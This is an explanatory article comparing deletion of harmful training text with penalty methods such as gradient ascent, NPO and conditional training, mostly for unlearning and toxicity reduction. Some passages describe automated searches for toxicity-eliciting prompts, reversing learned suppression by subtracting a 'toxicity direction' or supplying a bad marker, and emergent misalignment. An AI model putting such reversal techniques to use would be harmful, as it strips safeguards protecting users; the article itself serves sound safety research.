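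### The squeezing effect

Ren, who did this work with Danica Sutherland, calls this pattern the squeezing effect. In a simplified model, they show that a gradient-ascent step always lowers the probability of the penalized token and raises that of whichever other token was most likely before the step. Whether the remaining tokens' probabilities rise or fall depends on the distribution.

The effect comes from the rise in the other logits. If a step lowered only the harmful token's logit, by 0.80, the four probabilities would be 0.787, 0.101, 0.090 and 0.022, and the harmless tokens would all gain in proportion, as they do after deletion. But softmax divides by a total, so increasing that total also lowers the harmful token's probability. Raising the most likely token's logit adds the most to the total, so the gradient raises that logit the most. The larger total also lowers the probability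 of every token whose logit has hardly moved.

For small steps, there is a simple test of which harmless tokens gain. A token's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the average change, where the average weights each token by its probability. Under gradient ascent, this means that token $k$ gains only if

$$p_k > \sum_j p_j^2 - p ,$$

where the sum runs over all tokens, including the harmful one. In the example the sum is 0.537 and $p$ is 0.20, so a harmless token needs a probability above 0.337 to gain. The test is the same for unlikelihood, because the direction of the step is the same. The sum is large when the model is confident, so confident predictions leave fewer tokens above the threshold. A small $p$ also raises the threshold. Ren reports both as general trends.

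The next table shows one ascent step of size 1 from the same starting point, with a different token penalized in each row.

| Penalized token | Token at 0.70 | Token at 0.20 | Token at 0.08 | Token at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.70 | 0.596 | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| The one at 0.20 | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| The one at 0.02 | 0.806 | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

Penalizing the most likely token spreads its probability over all the others, while penalizing any other token mostly raises the probability of the most likely one. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Beyond the Sampled Token* for models that train on their own answers to mathematics problems. They therefore penalize a token in a wrong answer more heavily only if it was the model's most likely token.

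Gradient ascent does the most collateral damage when it penalizes the rarest token. That token's probability falls by only 0.016, but the likeliest token gains 0.106, and the other 0.090 comes from the two harmless tokens in between. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPS* that a penalty on a token with negligible probability mostly enlarges the softmax total, which lowers nearly everything else. An unlikelihood step on the same token leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, at 0.703, 0.199, 0.079 and 0.019. So unlikelihood squeezes about as badly as ascent when the harmful token is fairly likely, but does far less damage when the token is rare. The difference matters to a developer who penalizes documents about a subject that a filter has already removed from the rest of the corpus, because the model will give many of their tokens a low probability from the start.

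Squeezing can also defeat the purpose of the penalty, because the most likely remaining token may be harmful too. Yao and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to hurt people, where an untreated model's likely next words include "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire". If the developer penalizes a reply that starts with "Poison" and "Gun" is the most likely alternative, "Gun" gains the most probability. Deletion wouldn't give "Gun" this boost, but "Gun" would remain a likely answer unless the filter also caught the documents that contain it.

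A penalty lowers the probability of less likely tokens, which matters more the more often the model needs them. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's prediction at every token of the correct solutions to 1,000 problems. The true next token was the model's first choice 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time. The paper treats the other 16% as valid steps that a model would lose if it always took its first choice. This is probably too pessimistic, since the first choice may begin a different correct solution, but the result suggests that much useful text depends on tokens other than the most likely one.

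### From one step to a real model

The four-token example treats the logits as numbers that training can change independently. In a real network they all depend on the same weights, so the actual changes differ from the formulas. Real steps are also much smaller than the example's step of 1, though smaller steps in the example move every token's probability in the same direction. Ren's guarantees cover only one step on a model in which only the last layer is trained.

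Experiments on real models show the same pattern. Ren studied direct preference optimization (DPO) in models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question and is meant to raise the probability of the better answer and lower that of the worse one. After prolonged training, the probability of both answers fell, as did that of random strings of words that had never appeared in training. Only the tokens that the model already ranked first at each position became more probable.

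Ren also tested whether squeezing is worse when the penalized text is improbable. Before DPO, Ren trained one set of models on both the better and the worse answers, which made the worse answers more probable. When DPO then penalized them, other answers lost probability more slowly than in the ordinary procedure. This is good evidence for the mechanism but a poor remedy for harmful text, because the developer would first have to teach the model to produce it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, likewise attributes the problem to oversized gradients from answers the model already gives little probability. DPO's gradients shrink once the model separates the two answers well, but the paper finds that they often don't shrink enough.

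In principle, ordinary training can cancel the squeeze. If a developer takes an ascent step on a harmful token and an ordinary step of the same size on a harmless token in the same context, the $+p_k$ and $-p_k$ terms cancel. Only the logits of those two tokens change, so the probabilities of the other tokens stay in the same proportions to one another. But the cancellation is complete only at the first token where the two continuations differ, because after that the model predicts from different contexts. Ren tested this with a 16-token vocabulary and random sequences. Ordinary steps alone made the predictions flatter, while equal numbers of ordinary and ascent steps made them more peaked. When penalized documents are mixed into normal pretraining, the ordinary documents will rarely share a context with the harmful ones, so they can't be counted on to cancel the squeeze.

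A penalty can also differ from deletion after training has fully settled. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analyze a model that minimizes its loss on the retained data minus $\rho$ times its loss on the data to be forgotten. With $\rho$ at zero, the result is the retrained model, which is what deletion produces. Any positive $\rho$ generally moves the model away from it. For linear regression with one forgotten example, their formula says that the penalty pushes the prediction on that example further from the true answer than retraining would, by

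$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa} \times \text{the retrained model's error},$$

where $\kappa$ grows with $\rho$ and with how unlike the retained data the example is. The extra error is 11% of the retrained model's error when $\kappa$ is 0.1, equal to it at 0.5 and nine times as large at 0.9. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, it grows without limit.

Even if the penalty's strength is chosen to match the retrained model's loss, the two models' outputs can still differ. Zhao and colleagues found this with networks that classify handwritten digits. Several methods reached the same loss on the forgotten digit but gave different outputs from the retrained model and from each other. The four-token example shows how this can happen in a language model, because the loss on a harmful token depends only on that token's probability and not on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

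Yao and colleagues found that this loss can be misleading when they applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful replies had passed 60, so the model gave those exact replies almost no probability, but it still answered harmful prompts with other harmful text. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model replied to the same prompts with blank space.

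## Degenerate solutions and the methods that prevent them

A developer might be satisfied with blank replies to harmful prompts, but running gradient ascent for longer can make the model answer any prompt with nonsense. Most newer penalties modify gradient ascent to prevent this.

### A loss without a limit

Because the gradient-ascent loss, $\log p$, has no lower bound, no set of weights minimizes it, and training ends only when the developer stops it. Making a model ignorant of a harmful passage would require only a limited rise in its ordinary loss, $-\log p$. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that gave every token the same probability, regardless of context, would have an ordinary loss of log 32,000, or about 10.4 per token. At that point, gradient ascent would still push the passage's probability down at almost full strength. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the loss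 on harmful replies passed 60.

The gradient-ascent loss also has no term for text outside the harmful set. A model that repeats one word forever assigns almost no probability to a harmful passage, so it achieves a very good loss. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that gradient ascent produces to the loss's lack of a lower bound.

### What collapse looks like

"Direct Preference Optimization" compares DPO with a baseline that raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. The paper calls this baseline "unlikelihood", but it minimizes $\log p$ rather than $-\log(1-p)$, so it is gradient ascent on the worse answer combined with ordinary training on the better one. The resulting model's sample summaries of Reddit posts quickly broke down into dozens of repetitions of "when". Its answers were generally meaningless, so the paper omits the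 baseline from its summarization and dialogue comparisons.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*Negative Preference Optimization*, 2024) followed a collapse step by step on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns about all 200 and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. TOFU's forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Utility combines scores on the remaining authors, real people and general facts.

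On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. On the 5% task, utility soon fell to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Forget quality also fell, because a retrained model gives fluent wrong answers to questions about authors it has never seen, and gibberish does not resemble those answers. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence with newer Llama models, whose utility collapsed within tens of steps.

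Early stopping can avoid the worst of this, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop. A short run on a small forget set may do little harm. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* that gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU lowered Llama-2-7B's utility only from 0.624 to 0.599.

### Likelihood displacement

Ren found that under DPO, the better answer can lose probability along with the worse one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and the gap can widen while both lose probability.

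They first tested it on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

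The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train them to favor refusals over compliant answers. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Some of the probability that training took from refusals had gone to compliant answers.

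Ren and Sutherland suggested that the squeezing effect causes displacement. Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole explanation. They prove that the preferred token never loses probability in Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, because the upward push on that token offsets the squeeze. That model holds the network's internal representation of the prompt fixed, whereas real training changes it.

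A language model turns the context into a vector and computes each token's logit as the inner product of that vector with the token's output vector. DPO moves the context vector along the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. In the invented example below, the first coordinate stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis, so "No" is (1, 0) and "Never" is (1.2, 1). The model should prefer "No" to "Never", so a step of size 1 moves the context vector by (1, 0) - (1.2, 1), or (-0.2, -1).

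| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | -0.20 | 0.85 | 0.836 |
| Never | (1.2, 1) | -1.24 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Yes | (-1, 0) | +0.20 | 0.10 | 0.147 |

"No" and "Never" both express disagreement, and subtracting one output vector from the other cancels most of what they share. The difference points slightly toward agreement, so "Yes" becomes more likely. Training also adjusts the output vectors themselves, which favors "No", so displacement occurs only when the change in the context vector has a larger effect than that adjustment.

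For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score they call CHES. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the context vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2 .$$

Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement in every model tested. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding an ordinary training term on the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

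Developers use DPO successfully for many purposes, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that it always causes this kind of damage. But a developer who penalizes harmful text without providing a preferred alternative has even less control over which outputs become more likely instead.

### Retained-data and KL terms

The simplest remedy is to keep training on text the model should still handle well. The developer minimizes

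$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary loss on a sample of retained text and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers often call the combination of this term with gradient ascent GradDiff.

The sum still has no lower limit if the first term is gradient ascent. The developer can keep reducing it forever by making the harmful text less probable, as long as the loss on the retained sample rises more slowly. On the 1% TOFU task, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent with a retained-data term also peaked at the sixth step and then declined drastically. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that models trained with such a term produced gibberish.

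An alternative is to hold the model near its starting predictions. If $p_0(v)$ is the probability the original model gave to token $v$ and $p_\theta(v)$ is the current one, the developer adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)} ,$$

averaged over positions in retained text. An ordinary retained-data term looks only at the token that actually came next, while this one covers every token in the vocabulary. It becomes large when the model stops giving probability to something it used to consider possible, so it should counter the loss of uncommon tokens that squeezing causes. It has no effect at the very start, when the two sets of predictions are the same.

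Both terms require retained data and extra computation. The KL term also requires the original model's predictions, and it preserves that model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Yin and colleagues applied the KL term to general instructions unrelated to TOFU, because questions about forgotten and retained authors share many words, and the two losses would push the probabilities of those words in opposite directions. In their tests of a new penalty, utility was 0.149 with this KL term, 0.091 with no protective term and 0.080 with a different protective term applied to the retained authors.

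Barez and colleagues describe another option, applying gradient ascent only to the parameters most closely related to the target. This limits how much of the network can change, but the developer first has to find those parameters.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues changed the penalty itself. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the preferred answer. For a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

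$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the whole answer. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by an adaptive weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}} .$$

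The weight is 1 at the start, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. The weight approaches zero as the answer becomes much less probable than it was at the start. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight is 0.89 after a tenfold fall in probability and 0.18 after a ten-billionfold fall. In a 50-token answer, a 37% drop in the probability of each token produces a ten-billionfold fall. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

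The unlikelihood loss also weakens as the unwanted text becomes less probable, but it depends on each token's current probability, while NPO compares the whole answer's current probability with its starting probability. NPO therefore pushes hard at first even on text to which the model already assigned a low probability. For a single answer, NPO moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, so it doesn't remove the squeezing effect.

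Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic-regression setting, the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. As a rough illustration, suppose each gradient-ascent step lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.1, and NPO multiplies that change by $W$, with $\beta$ set to 1. After 1,000 steps, the log-probability has fallen by 100 under gradient ascent and by about 5.3 under NPO. After 10,000 steps, it has fallen by 1,000 and about 7.6, respectively.

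The retained-data term remains important. On the 10% TOFU task, NPO with this term was the only method in the study that both passed the forget-quality threshold and preserved most of the model's utility. Raising the term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, perhaps because the higher weight helped the model keep the form of a fluent answer while it lost the facts. Forget quality declined at weights above 2.

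Later experiments were less favorable to NPO. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found that NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11 on the 5% TOFU task. They suspected that NPO penalized ordinary words such as "the" and "is" along with the private details, so they had GPT-4 pick out the words that mattered and penalized only those. Utility still fell by 74%. Adding an ordinary training term for the harmless words in the same answers slowed the decline.

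Zhou and colleagues then replaced the probabilities in NPO with logits. A token's probability can fall because other tokens' logits rise, so penalizing only the token's own logit avoids rewarding those rises. This kept most of the model's utility at a similar level of forgetting. The method needs an extra step to label the words, and labeling mistakes would leave private details untouched or penalize harmless language.

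Another successor, SimNPO, removes the comparison with the original model, which saves the computation of running that model. It also adjusts for the length of the answer, so that length alone does not change the penalty.

### Smoothed gradient ascent

Label smoothing is an older technique that trains a classifier toward slightly softened targets, such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0 and 0. Pang and colleagues extend it to whole texts. They match each harmful text with $K-1$ harmless ones and minimize

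$$-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right)\ell_{\text{harmful}} \;-\; \frac{r}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\ell_k ,$$

where each $\ell$ is an ordinary loss and $r$ is the smoothing rate. At $r=0$ this is gradient ascent. A negative $r$ trains on the harmless texts in the usual way and strengthens the penalty on the harmful one. With three harmless texts and $r$ at -0.8, the harmful loss has a weight of -1.6 and each harmless loss a weight of 0.2. A positive $r$ weakens the main penalty but also penalizes the harmless texts slightly.

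The method also requires finding or generating the harmless texts, which came from similar retained examples or from GPT-4o-mini. The best $r$ varied by model. On the 1% TOFU task, a rate of -4 raised OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405 and lowered its utility slightly, from 0.485 to 0.475. Phi-1.5B's forget quality rose only from 0.054 to 0.097, and no rate raised Llama-2-7B's above the 0.007 reached with gradient ascent.

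These gains don't show that smoothing prevents collapse, because gradient ascent had not collapsed on this task. The formula still contains an unlimited penalty on the harmful text, so a long enough run could presumably collapse.

### Stopping at a threshold

A developer can instead decide in advance how improbable is improbable enough. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compare each harmful token with the model's $k$ most likely alternatives. If $z$ is the harmful token's logit and $z_j$ are those of the alternatives, the margin is

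$$m = z - \log\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j} .$$

Their method, MASC, penalizes a token until its share of the probability within this small group is below a chosen threshold $\rho$. This is the same as requiring $m$ to be below $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\max\!\left(0,\; m-\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}+\eta\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a safety margin. A token far enough below the threshold contributes no gradient. MASC adds a KL term on retained text and stops the whole run once no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the tokens in a small sample of harmful passages exceed the threshold.

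The threshold also limits verbatim copying. If at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the tokens in a $T$-token passage have probabilities at or below it, the probability of reproducing the passage exactly is at most $\rho^{(1-\alpha)T}$. For a 100-token passage with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is less than one in $10^{27}$. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases.

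*BLADE* (2026) sets a threshold on the model's uncertainty instead. For a prediction with entropy $H$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its loss is

$$\max(0,\;\tau\log V - H) .$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the penalty stops once the model's uncertainty equals that of a uniform choice among about 358 tokens. This spreads the probability out, whereas gradient ascent can concentrate it on one alternative. But a model retrained without a harmful passage would still predict many of the passage's ordinary words confidently, so high uncertainty at every token is a poor approximation of deleting the passage from the training data.

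### How the remedies compare

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested most of these methods on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well each model's answers match the correct ones. A good method should score close to the retrained model in every column.

| Method | News: forgotten | News: retained | Books: forgotten | Books: retained |
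|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained model | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent + retained data | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0 | 41.2 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO + KL | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| SimNPO | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 47.8 | 42.0 | 22.4 | 60.8 |
| MASC | 19.4 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

NPO alone did no better than gradient ascent here, so its slower divergence was evidently still too fast. Adding the KL term prevented this failure on both tasks, but on the news task the model also kept most of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. MASC came close to the retrained model on the books task and took 65 seconds, compared with 2,570 for NPO with the KL term. On the news task it lost more than half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep, which its automatic stopping rule couldn't detect because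 it checks only the harmful passages.

Rankings also change between studies. On the 10% TOFU task, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that RMU caused almost no forgetting, and the model's answers still overlapped 92% with the originals. Yin and colleagues tested a smaller model on the same task and found that RMU caused more forgetting than NPO and kept nearly twice the utility. The settings and models differ, so neither result settles which method is better.

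Yin and colleagues also found a drawback shared by the methods that avoid collapse. They ran 14 methods on three sizes of Llama model and compared the probability of each correct token with that of its strongest competitor. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the correct token was still more probable relative to that competitor than in the retrained model. The one exception, gradient ascent with retained data on the largest model, had collapsed.

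They then added a penalty that applies until the model passes that point. This increased forgetting but reduced average utility on TOFU from 0.27 to 0.11. General knowledge declined less. For 11 of the 14 methods, scores on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.03 in the two larger models.

### Why deletion avoids the problem

Deletion changes only which documents the ordinary loss covers. It adds no forget term, and the ordinary loss can't fall below zero. A model can still overfit if the developer repeats the remaining documents too often. But nothing in training pushes the model toward nonsense, so a developer who deletes too much biology should still get a fluent model, though it will know little biology.

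## Deletion and penalties compared on toxic text

Unlike deletion, a penalty can make a model collapse, so a developer needs a good reason to choose it. Researchers have compared the methods most directly on toxic language, meaning insults, threats and other abuse. In two of three such studies, the penalty made models much harder to prompt into producing abuse than deletion did. In all three, it also made them worse at predicting some harmless text.

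### Penalizing toxic sentences throughout pretraining

Korbak and colleagues published the earliest of these studies in 2023. They trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They ran the experiment separately for three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. For toxic language, the scorer was Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic.

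Deletion removed every document whose average toxicity score was too high. The penalty applied an unlikelihood loss to individual sentences whose score was too high and the ordinary loss to the rest. The comparison is therefore partly between judging whole documents and judging single sentences.

Both methods made toxic text much rarer when the models wrote without a prompt. Korbak and colleagues then had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, search for prompts that would produce toxic replies. In each of ten rounds, it received four prompts, selected to favor those that had worked well, and wrote 20 new ones. The most effective prompt against an ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the penalized model, the most effective prompt was the single letter "B", and the replies averaged 0.008. Deletion also made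 the model more robust to these prompts, but the penalty was far more effective than any other method.

The penalized model was bad at ordinary prediction, though, with very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of text-classification tasks, it still averaged 68.8, compared with 71.0 for deletion, 72.1 for ordinary training, and 53.4 for a network that started the same tasks with random weights. The penalty seems to have damaged the model's predictions more than its internal representation of text.

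A very strict threshold may explain some of this. Korbak and colleagues list it as 0.00078 for both methods, which apparently means that they penalized any sentence with more than a 0.078% chance of being toxic. The ordinary model's own text averaged 1.41%, so the penalty probably covered many harmless sentences.

The penalty reduced text containing personal information only slightly. The penalized model was also the least robust of all to hostile prompts, although its LAMBADA accuracy matched that of the ordinary model. One plausible reason for the small reduction is that the unlikelihood loss has little effect on tokens that are already improbable. Abuse relies on a fairly small set of common words, which the loss penalizes repeatedly. Any particular surname or phone number is already improbable, and a model that becomes less likely to produce one number can still produce another.

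Korbak and colleagues estimated general ability by how far each model's predictions diverged from those of a larger OpenAI model, GPT-3 or (for code) Codex. By this measure, deletion did the most damage of any method on personal information and code. The personal-information scorer flagged names of people, places and organizations, so deletion probably removed a lot of news and history. But the divergence measure favors models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was. On HumanEval, which tests whether models can write working programs, deletion was the only method that matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

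### Conditional training

Conditional training, which neither deletes nor penalizes any text, did best overall in this study. It puts a marker before each sentence, one for good sentences and another for bad, and trains the model on everything with the ordinary loss. When the trained model generates text, the software starts the text with the good marker and prevents the model from producing the bad one.

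In the earlier example of 100 documents with the same opening, 20 continued with a harmful token. If markers come before the opening, the model can learn that the harmful token always follows the bad marker and never the good one. After the good marker, it should then give the three harmless tokens the same probabilities as if the harmful documents had been deleted. This avoids squeezing the less common tokens, and the model still learns from the 20 harmful documents.

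Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and LAMBADA accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training. The most effective hostile prompt scored 0.16, which is much better than 0.96 but far worse than the penalized model's 0.008. On personal information, the worst prompt scored 0.058 against the conditionally trained model and 0.036 against the ordinarily trained one, although conditional training did better on average across prompts.

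The drawback is that the model has learned to write abuse and will do so if given the other marker. Wang and colleagues object that this leaves it vulnerable, especially if the weights are public and an attacker can manipulate the markers.

Later evidence on markers is mixed. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two markers that label training text with its toxicity, one using a number and the other a sentence. It measured toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. On ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target minorities and other groups, the model trained on clean text scored 41.4, and the models trained with labels scored 22.0 and 19.0. The labels barely helped on RealToxicityPrompts, which uses unfinished passages that tend to bring out abuse. The labeled models scored 28.3 and 30.1 there, compared with 31.2 for the clean-text model.

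A label can reduce toxic output without describing toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports on labeling text with the website it came from. Starting a text with English Wikipedia's address reduced toxic output even in a model trained without such labels, and reduced it further in one trained with them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning marker through unsafe passages, at positions amounting to 5% of their length. While the model writes, the software steers it away from continuations likely to contain the marker.

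Markers may also help contain bad behavior that a model learns later. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a "quarantine" mode in which AI systems misbehave. They then fine-tuned it to give dangerous advice, with the quarantine marker in the prompt. Without the marker, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the quarantine documents. However, prompts similar to those from the fine-tuning brought back some of the behavior even without the marker, and the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was a harmful assistant worked at least as well.

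### Choosing which tokens to penalize

A penalty on a whole sentence also lowers the probability of its harmless words. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) penalized only 2% of the tokens in its corpus, chosen by their estimated effect on the model.

They used influence functions, which estimate how training on a piece of text changes what a model later produces. Let $g_{\text{tox}}$ be the average gradient of the log-probability of toxic continuations. This is the direction in which the weights have to move to make such continuations more likely. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the same for harmless continuations. If the model gives a training token probability $p$, the token's score is

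$$(g_{\text{tox}}-g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \log p ,$$

where $H^{-1}$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The score is high if ordinary training on the token would favor toxic continuations over harmless ones. Subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$ stops words such as "the" from scoring highly, because they make both kinds of continuation more likely.

A simpler version, which scored whole training examples and did not subtract $g_{\text{safe}}$, worked poorly for choosing what to delete. When Coalson and colleagues removed the half of the examples with the highest scores, toxicity fell by only a third and perplexity rose by 21%. They therefore selected individual tokens in the top 1% by score, starting with the documents where these were most concentrated, and added one neighboring token on each side. They applied gradient ascent to the selected tokens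 and the ordinary loss to everything else.

The researchers trained each model from scratch on four passes through a billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained other models after deleting every example with a Detoxify score above 0.25 and substituting clean text. They then generated 25 continuations for each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, and counted a prompt as toxic if Detoxify gave at least one of its continuations a score of 0.5 or more. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

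| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Deletion with a word list | 44.8% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Deletion with Detoxify | 35.7% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| Penalty on selected tokens | 6.5% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

The penalty was far more effective, but it raised perplexity by 19%, which is a large increase. An untreated model with 410 million parameters had a perplexity of 20.80, so the penalized model predicted web text worse than a model less than half its size. Perplexity rose by only 4% for the smallest model, which had 160 million parameters, but by 29% for one with the Llama-3.2-1B architecture. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models suffered more because they had too little training data, and expect the method to work well at scale. They haven't tested either idea, because all their pretraining runs used the same billion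 tokens.

The test used the same classifier as the filter, which should favor deletion, although the researchers also used it to pick the toxic continuations behind their scores. They repeated the test with a classifier trained to detect subtler prejudice, and the penalty still reduced toxicity more than deletion did, but by a smaller margin. The shares of toxic prompts were 56% with no treatment, 41% with Detoxify deletion and 23% with the penalty.

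These results don't show whether the advantage comes from the penalty or from the choice of tokens, because both changed at once. In an experiment on the 410-million-parameter model that helps separate the two, Coalson and colleagues selected tokens the same way but only masked their loss.

| Treatment of Pythia-410M | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Deletion with Detoxify | 33.4% | 20.60 |
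| Selected tokens masked | 26% | 20.78 |
| Selected tokens penalized | 9% | 21.88 |

Masking the selected tokens reduced toxicity more than deletion did, without raising perplexity, so a good part of the penalty's advantage over deletion comes from the choice of tokens. Penalizing those tokens instead of masking them cut the remaining toxicity by about two-thirds but caused essentially all the loss of fluency.

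Selection can have an even larger effect in other settings. *TAME* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, here flawed medical advice, starts misbehaving in general. The researchers estimated each token's contribution to the problem and used these estimates to choose a small fraction of tokens to mask. Masking them reduced the misbehavior 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. In the Llama model, the tokens that contributed most tended to express more certainty than the advice deserved. Masking them worsened the model's predictions of this overconfident language much more than its predictions of medical content.

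How well the penalty works also depends on which tokens are selected. When Coalson and colleagues penalized the high-scoring tokens without their neighbors, 43% of prompts led to toxic output, more than with deletion. Penalizing two neighbors on each side instead of one gave 45%, probably because this penalized too much harmless text.

The results were also sensitive to the other settings. Penalizing 2.5% of tokens instead of 2% raised perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3. When the penalty had more weight than the ordinary loss, the models collapsed into repeating tokens endlessly. More than 80% of prompts then counted as toxic, either because the repeated tokens were offensive or because Detoxify misclassified them.

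Coalson and colleagues also studied how the penalized Pythia-1B avoided abuse. They took the average difference between its activations on toxic and harmless prompts as a "toxicity direction". Adding this direction to the activations during generation had no effect. When they subtracted it, Detoxify flagged the model's output as toxic for every prompt, whereas the same operation made an ordinary model less toxic. This suggests that the penalized model actively suppresses abuse and that someone with access to the weights could reverse the suppression, although some of the flagged text may have been gibberish.

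### Recognizing toxic text without producing it

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to recognize abuse without learning to write it. They reran the end of OLMo 1B's pretraining on four billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier labeled the sentences in these documents as harmless (97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) or definitely toxic (34 million).

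Wang and colleagues trained one model on all of this text in the ordinary way. They trained a second only on the harmless sentences, which amounts to deleting the others. For a third, they masked the loss on the possibly and definitely toxic sentences. A fourth received an unlikelihood penalty on the definitely toxic sentences and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones. They had first tried penalizing both groups, but this slightly degraded the model because many of the possibly toxic sentences were harmless. Masking was less sensitive to harmless sentences being treated as toxic.

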